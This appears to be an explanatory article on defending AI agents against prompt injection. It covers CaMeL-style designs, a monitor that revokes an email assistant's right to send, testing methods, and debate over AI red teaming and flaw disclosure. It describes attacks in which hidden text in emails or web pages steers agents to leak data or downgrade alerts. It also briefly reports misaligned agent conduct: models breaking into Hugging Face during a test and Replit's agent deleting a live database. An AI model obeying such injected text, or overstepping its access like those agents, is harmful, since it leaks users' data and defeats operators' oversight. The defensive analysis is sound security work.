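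Their own agent runs on software whose labelling rules they proved correct in a machine-checked proof. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. No rule about the origin of data can distinguish this attack from the task, because the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in the file. Debenedetti and colleagues had encountered the same case and excluded it from what CaMeL protects against.

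A fixed plan also fails when the next step depends on the outside text, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that CaMeL's protection also breaks down in teams of agents when one agent passes a stranger's words to another as a request. The second agent's planning model then reads the injected instruction directly.

Simplified versions of CaMeL may not work. *INFUSE* (2026) tested one, along with an adaptation of Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and the Progent adaptation cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These results apply only to the adaptations, which controlled shell commands, but they are a reason to test products labeled "CaMeL-style" rather than trust the label.

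Other designers accept a weaker guarantee in return for a more useful agent. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and passes only short hints to a second agent, which acts. This design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks, but there is no proof that it blocks every cleverly written malicious hint.

### An email assistant that loses its right to send

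Suppose an employee's AI assistant can read mail, search files and send messages. All its requests go through a monitor, which is conventional software that allows or refuses them. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, which includes a stranger's message with hidden instructions to forward the latest contract.

1. The session begins with the right to read and the right to send.
2. The assistant asks to open the stranger's message. The monitor first removes the right to send, then hands over the text.
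3. The model falls for the hidden text and asks to send the contract.
4. The monitor refuses, and records the attempt.
5. The employee gets the summary.

The order in step 2 matters because an agent that gives up the right to send even one step too late may already have sent something. Dongol analysed versions of an agent that gave up this right at different moments, and only the version that did so before any untrusted text arrived was safe against every attack in the model.

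Dongol also proved a general result, again with a computer checking each step. If, when untrusted text first arrives, a monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call, hidden text can't make the agent leak anything extra. "Extra" means information that an outsider couldn't have obtained from the same agent if its model never followed outside instructions. Suppose an assistant sends the user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting. Those times aren't extra, even if hidden text makes the assistant send them, but a password reset code that hidden text makes it add would be.

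The proof covers agents that fix their plan before reading, and attacks in which each injected instruction makes a single call. It doesn't cover the many agents in use whose model chooses each step as it goes. It also assumes attackers can't learn anything from the timing of messages.

The drawback is that the assistant can't answer the stranger. It could save a draft for the employee to send by hand, or the monitor could allow a message that the employee has approved. The approval must cover the exact recipient and text. If it covers only "the next email", hidden text can trigger a different email first, which uses up the approval and blocks the employee's reply. Even exact approval depends on a person who may be tired, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker can hide data in characters that don't show on the screen.

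A tester can examine most of this assistant as conventional software:

| Part | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the right to send | Open a stranger's message, then call the send tool | Pass or fail |
| Order of events | Check that the right disappears before the text reaches the model | Pass or fail |
| Other ways out | Try web requests, calendar invitations, shared files and images in the summary | Pass or fail |
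| Definition of a stranger | Use a message that a colleague forwarded, or a calendar entry that an outsider wrote | Pass or fail |
| New session | Check that nothing from the stranger's message remains when the right returns | Pass or fail |
| The model's resistance | Try many attacks many times | A rate |
| Accuracy of the summary | Compare many summaries with the messages | A rate |

The tests in the first five rows don't need a language model. The tester can replace it with a short script that tries to send something after every message it reads. This is a harder test than waiting for an attack to succeed against a real model, and it gives the same result each time. One exception is an agent that makes several requests at once. The monitor has to handle them one at a time, and a mistake in how it does this may appear only when two requests arrive almost together.

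Testers can also use Dongol's method for disproving security. They run the assistant twice with the same hostile email but a different secret each time, such as an account number, and compare what an outsider could see. If the two runs differ in a way that the task can't explain, the assistant leaks. The image test in the table matters for the same reason. EchoLeak sent its data out through the address of an image, without sending an email.

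Some attacks do harm without leaking anything. Hidden text could make the assistant delete a message or tell the employee that a false invoice is genuine, and removing the assistant's right to send prevents neither. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the analysis to such attacks with an example from banking. A list of approved payees stops an agent from paying the attacker, but hidden text could still make the agent pay a listed company twice. The payment system would also need a rule against paying the same bill again, which a tester could check like any other rule.

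The monitor's records are also useful after the test. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed requests may reveal one early. If an assistant keeps trying to send mail after losing permission, the security team has a reason to read the messages the assistant has just opened.

### Better-trained models

No monitor can check whether a summary is honest, so the model's resistance to attack still matters, and it has improved quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks from Gray Swan's fixed collection succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, down from 6.5% against Fable 5, released in June. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen, at 4.1%.

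OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so their figures aren't comparable. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by an automated attacker and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

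Anthropic warns that a fixed collection of attacks, like the one behind the 1.0%, can create a false sense of security. Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker succeeded on 12.80% of attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks, even with Anthropic's extra probes on, and at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Dongol cites earlier work in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

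Once the agent has lost the right to send, the monitor refuses every attempt to send, however well the attack is worded. But this holds only for the actions the monitor controls, and only while the software around the model works as its designers assumed.

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browser agents, but also noted that OpenAI had admitted the problem may never be fully solved. Whether a low failure rate is good enough for a company choosing an agent depends largely on what a successful attack could do. It may be good enough for summaries, since an employee can check a doubtful one against the original message. For payments and outgoing mail, the company can have other software refuse the request. David C advises that a task may not be a good use for a language model if it leaves no room for such a check and the company can't accept the remaining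 risk.

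## Is agent testing a branch of security testing or a new discipline?

The email assistant needs conventional tests of its permissions and repeated attacks on its model. Researchers disagree about whether both kinds of testing belong to one profession.

### Attackers take the easiest way in

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should be a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming. An agent consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and attackers go for whichever layer is weakest. Testers who attack only the model, or only the software, therefore don't imitate a real attacker. The 2025 incidents fit this argument. The Drift intruder used stolen tokens, and EchoLeak combined a prompt injection with a server-side request forgery.

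Testing components separately can also give the wrong answer about the whole system. Components that are safe alone may be dangerous together. Engineers can also build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls, which is the premise of CaMeL and similar designs.

Security testers also have procedures that AI testers would otherwise have to invent. They write a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, resources and methods, and agree on rules of engagement. They report flaws through coordinated disclosure, telling the vendor privately and allowing time for a repair before publishing. Sinha and colleagues think it would be quicker and cheaper to extend these procedures than to start again, since security testers have already adapted them to the internet, the cloud and connected devices. The evaluations that reached real companies in 2026 lacked proper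 rules of engagement, which supports this view.

Sinha and colleagues answer the objection that prompt injection has no complete fix by arguing that security engineers have lived with such flaws before. Spectre is a class of attacks that exploit the way modern processors work ahead on guesses, and nobody can fully protect existing designs against it. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design but too widespread to replace. In such cases engineers block the attacks they know about, make others harder and add further layers of defence.

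The comparison with Spectre is limited because a Spectre attack usually takes expert knowledge, while anyone who can write an email can attempt a prompt injection. Security testers know how to manage a flaw they can't repair, but they have less experience with one that so many people can try to exploit.

### Two bodies of research that rarely meet

Sinha and colleagues also compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming, using an earlier review by much the same group. They recorded which stages of a test each paper covered.

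Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none described agreeing on the terms of the test beforehand, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software. The cybersecurity papers covered more stages of testing, but none described a team exploiting an AI component.

These are research papers, and someone writing about a new attack has little reason to describe a contract with a client. Commercial testers may do more. But the Cloud Security Alliance's practitioner guide to testing agents also excluded conventional application testing. A company that hired one specialist of each kind could still have nobody testing the connection between the model and the payment system.

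Several members of the group work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The institute houses CERT, which has handled reports of software flaws for decades, so it has an interest in keeping AI flaws within the existing system.

### Harms without a break-in, and systems that turn on their owners

Security testers traditionally check whether someone can read secrets, change data without permission or make a system unavailable. A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to stop taking medication does none of these things. Even Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in psychologists for such risks, and chemists or virologists to judge whether a model helps people make weapons. They also recommend support for the testers, who may spend days reading disturbing material.

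These harms account for many of the publicly reported incidents. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compared AI vendors' disclosure policies with 320 reported incidents and with academic research. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while vendors and academics concentrated on technical flaws.

A second argument for treating agent testing as a separate discipline is that the agent itself may be the adversary. A threat model normally describes an outsider or a dishonest employee. A misaligned agent, one that pursues something its developers did not intend, can do harm without either. Sinha and colleagues compare it to an insider threat, and wrote in September 2025 that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk or had misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. Ten months later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging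 Face during a test without being told to by an outsider.

A company can restrict an employee's access without knowing the employee's motives, and it can restrict an agent's access in the same way, so that part of the work is ordinary security. Finding out what an agent would do if the restrictions failed takes methods that few penetration testers have needed, such as rerunning a model many times from the same point in a transcript.

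CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes attacking a model through prompts from attacking the software around it. The two kinds of test need different expertise and test environments, and neither can replace the other. This is a good reason to have specialists, but they can work in the same team.

### Why some want separate channels for AI flaws

A report of a software flaw usually names a version that has the flaw, and later one that doesn't. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this suits AI poorly. There is no clear line between a vulnerable model and a repaired one. Most models run on the provider's servers, where outsiders may not be able to see the version or reproduce a flaw after the provider changes something. The same attack may also work on models from several developers.

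Those who want agent testing to be a separate discipline therefore want disclosure centres just for AI, and separate rules for AI bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes how a centre could tag reports and distribute them to organisations that subscribe to those tags. For example, Meta might subscribe to every report about one of its Llama models, and a government agency to every report about cybersecurity.

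Both sides can cite the same case. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data and told OpenAI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after notifying the company. Sinha and colleagues point out that Google later released models with the same flaw. A new centre might have warned Google, but so might CERT, which already coordinates the disclosure of flaws that affect several vendors.

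EchoLeak is evidence that the existing disclosure process can work for agents, since its discoverers published it only after Microsoft had repaired it. But only Microsoft had to act, and it could block the route by which the data left. When a flaw has no repair, a publication deadline puts less useful pressure on the vendor. Sinha and colleagues accept that such flaws may need longer deadlines and more coordination.

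### "Security theater" and what came after

Part of the dispute is whether AI red teaming was rigorous enough to count as a discipline. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times but defined it so loosely that it covered almost any structured search for flaws. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* noted that year that some experts thought "prompt hacking" was closer to stress testing than to red teaming in cybersecurity.

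Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. All six uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Specific examples became public for only half of the exercises. Two lasted six or seven months, whereas crowdsourced testers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce.

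"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. The paper still saw value in red teaming, because it had found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. It also acknowledged that companies might do better work in private.

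Some practice has since improved. In 2023, competitors at the hacker conference DEF CON looked for single prompts that produced bad answers. In 2024, according to CSET, they had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce one. The organisers counted behaviour as a flaw if it significantly violated the model card, the developer's description of how the model should behave. Human judges still spent the whole weekend deciding which reports qualified.

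In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues still found AI red teaming too narrowly focused on models. They want teams to start before development begins and ask whether the task needs AI at all, which goes well beyond a penetration test. They recommend borrowing from cybersecurity but concede that its methods may not transfer, because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend so much on the people around them.

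### A new definition of penetration

The DEF CON rule measured failure against the developer's own description. In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed measuring it against the system's purpose instead. Under their definition, testers have penetrated an AI system when they show that an attacker could feasibly make it violate an operational objective, under a stated threat model. An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system should maintain even under attack. An attacker could cause a violation by planting a misleading sentence as well as by stealing a password.

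Their example is an assistant at a company's security desk. It summarises alerts, looks up information about suspicious websites, recommends how serious each incident is and updates the tickets that analysts work from. Its objective is that no serious incident should be downgraded, closed or left out of escalation without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker has no login and can't alter the model, but can choose text the assistant will read, such as a file name or a web page. The test could go like this:

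1. Give the assistant a known serious alert and check that it recommends escalation.
2. On a website connected with the attack, publish what looks like a software-update page. Include text that tells automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives.
3. Submit the same alert again, so that the assistant looks up the site and reads the page.
4. Repeat this many times. Record the model version, the settings, the retrieved pages, the tool calls and the final state of each ticket.
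5. Compare the results with failure criteria written before the test.

The first step checks whether the assistant would underrate the alert anyway, which would be a different problem. Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and report no trials.

The definition is useful here because a tester who looked only for unauthorised access might report nothing. If the attack works, the company overlooks a real intrusion, but the attacker gains no access to the security desk's systems.

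A test can end in one of five verdicts. The examples in the right-hand column are invented:

| Verdict | When it applies | At the security desk |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | The attack leads to a violation repeatedly, or often enough | The assistant closes the ticket without an analyst |
| Conditional penetration | It does so only with certain settings or permissions | This happens only if the assistant may close tickets |
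| Behavioural susceptibility | The attack changes behaviour but violates no objective | The summary repeats the page's claim, but the assistant still escalates |
| Non-security model failure | The system is wrong, but no feasible attack caused it | The assistant underrates the alert in step 1 |
| No observed penetration | The attacks tried did not work | Every run ends in escalation |

### Would two testers reach the same verdict?

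If the assistant closes the ticket by itself on most runs, they probably would. Other results are harder to classify.

Suppose the assistant recommends closing the ticket, but the analyst checks the logs and refuses. The example's failure criteria include recommending closure despite evidence of an attack, so one tester reports a confirmed penetration. But the objective only forbids closing an incident without sufficient evidence and confirmation, and nobody closed the incident, so a second tester reports behavioural susceptibility.

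Or suppose the assistant escalates the incident but leaves one of six suspicious internet addresses out of its summary. The criteria forbid omitting "relevant" signs of an attack, and testers may disagree about whether the omitted address was relevant. They may also disagree about whether an attack that works in three runs out of 100 counts, because the definition sets no minimum success rate. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the rate weighed against the possible damage, which is sensible, but testers could still disagree about the result.

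They acknowledge that objectives depend on context and are "partly normative", meaning they involve value judgements as well as facts. They give no data on how often testers agree. Researchers could measure this by giving two testers the same 100 transcripts and comparing their verdicts. Piao and colleagues similarly checked their own classification of policy texts. Two people independently labelled 100 passages and reached an agreement score of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

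Feffer and colleagues distinguish risks that people disagree about, such as what counts as hate speech, from risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as a leak of private data. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with the first kind and 19 only with the second.

A company can move part of its objective into the second group by rewriting it as a rule, such as "No ticket that starts as serious may close without an analyst's name in the approval field." Two testers are unlikely to disagree about whether that rule was broken. But a ticket would satisfy it even if a misleading summary had persuaded a tired analyst to approve, so the company also needs criteria that call for judgement. The company and the testers should work through some borderline examples before the test, when neither side knows which verdict would suit it.

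Whoever writes the objectives has much control over the result. A vendor could choose a narrow objective and pass easily, much as some public bodies reportedly limited the scope of their CHECK tests.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues' proposal extends security testing to deceived agents but leaves out agents that go wrong by themselves, so their definition does not settle the wider dispute. They mention misalignment among the paths to penetration, but they require an adversary who induces the behaviour. Replit's agent deleted a live database without an adversary, so under their scheme that was a "non-security model failure".

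### Who tests, what is in scope and where reports go

One mixed team is better than two separate teams for testing an agent that can spend money or send data. If two teams tested the shop's refund agent, each could assume that the other had checked the refund limit. A security firm can form a mixed team by hiring a specialist in language models. But a security tester would be a poor choice to lead the testing of a chatbot that gives mental health advice.

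Scope also determines which flaws outsiders can report. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% addressed AI flaws in their policies. Of the policies that did, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, and 17% accepted reports of false statements by a model. A researcher who finds a way to make an agent ignore its rules may therefore have to describe the flaw as a data leak before the vendor will review it.

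People who do find a channel for reporting problems face inconsistent forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and whether the person reporting had used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

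A new institution for AI flaws would also need people to maintain it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Vulnerability Database, which volunteers contribute to, had 40 public entries, all from 2022 and 2023.

Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting flaws to both old and new institutions. A reporter can send one report to several developers, to CERT and to databases of AI incidents. The form has six required questions. Early on, the reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and the answers determine which questions come next. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and tried early versions with security researchers, but they have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.
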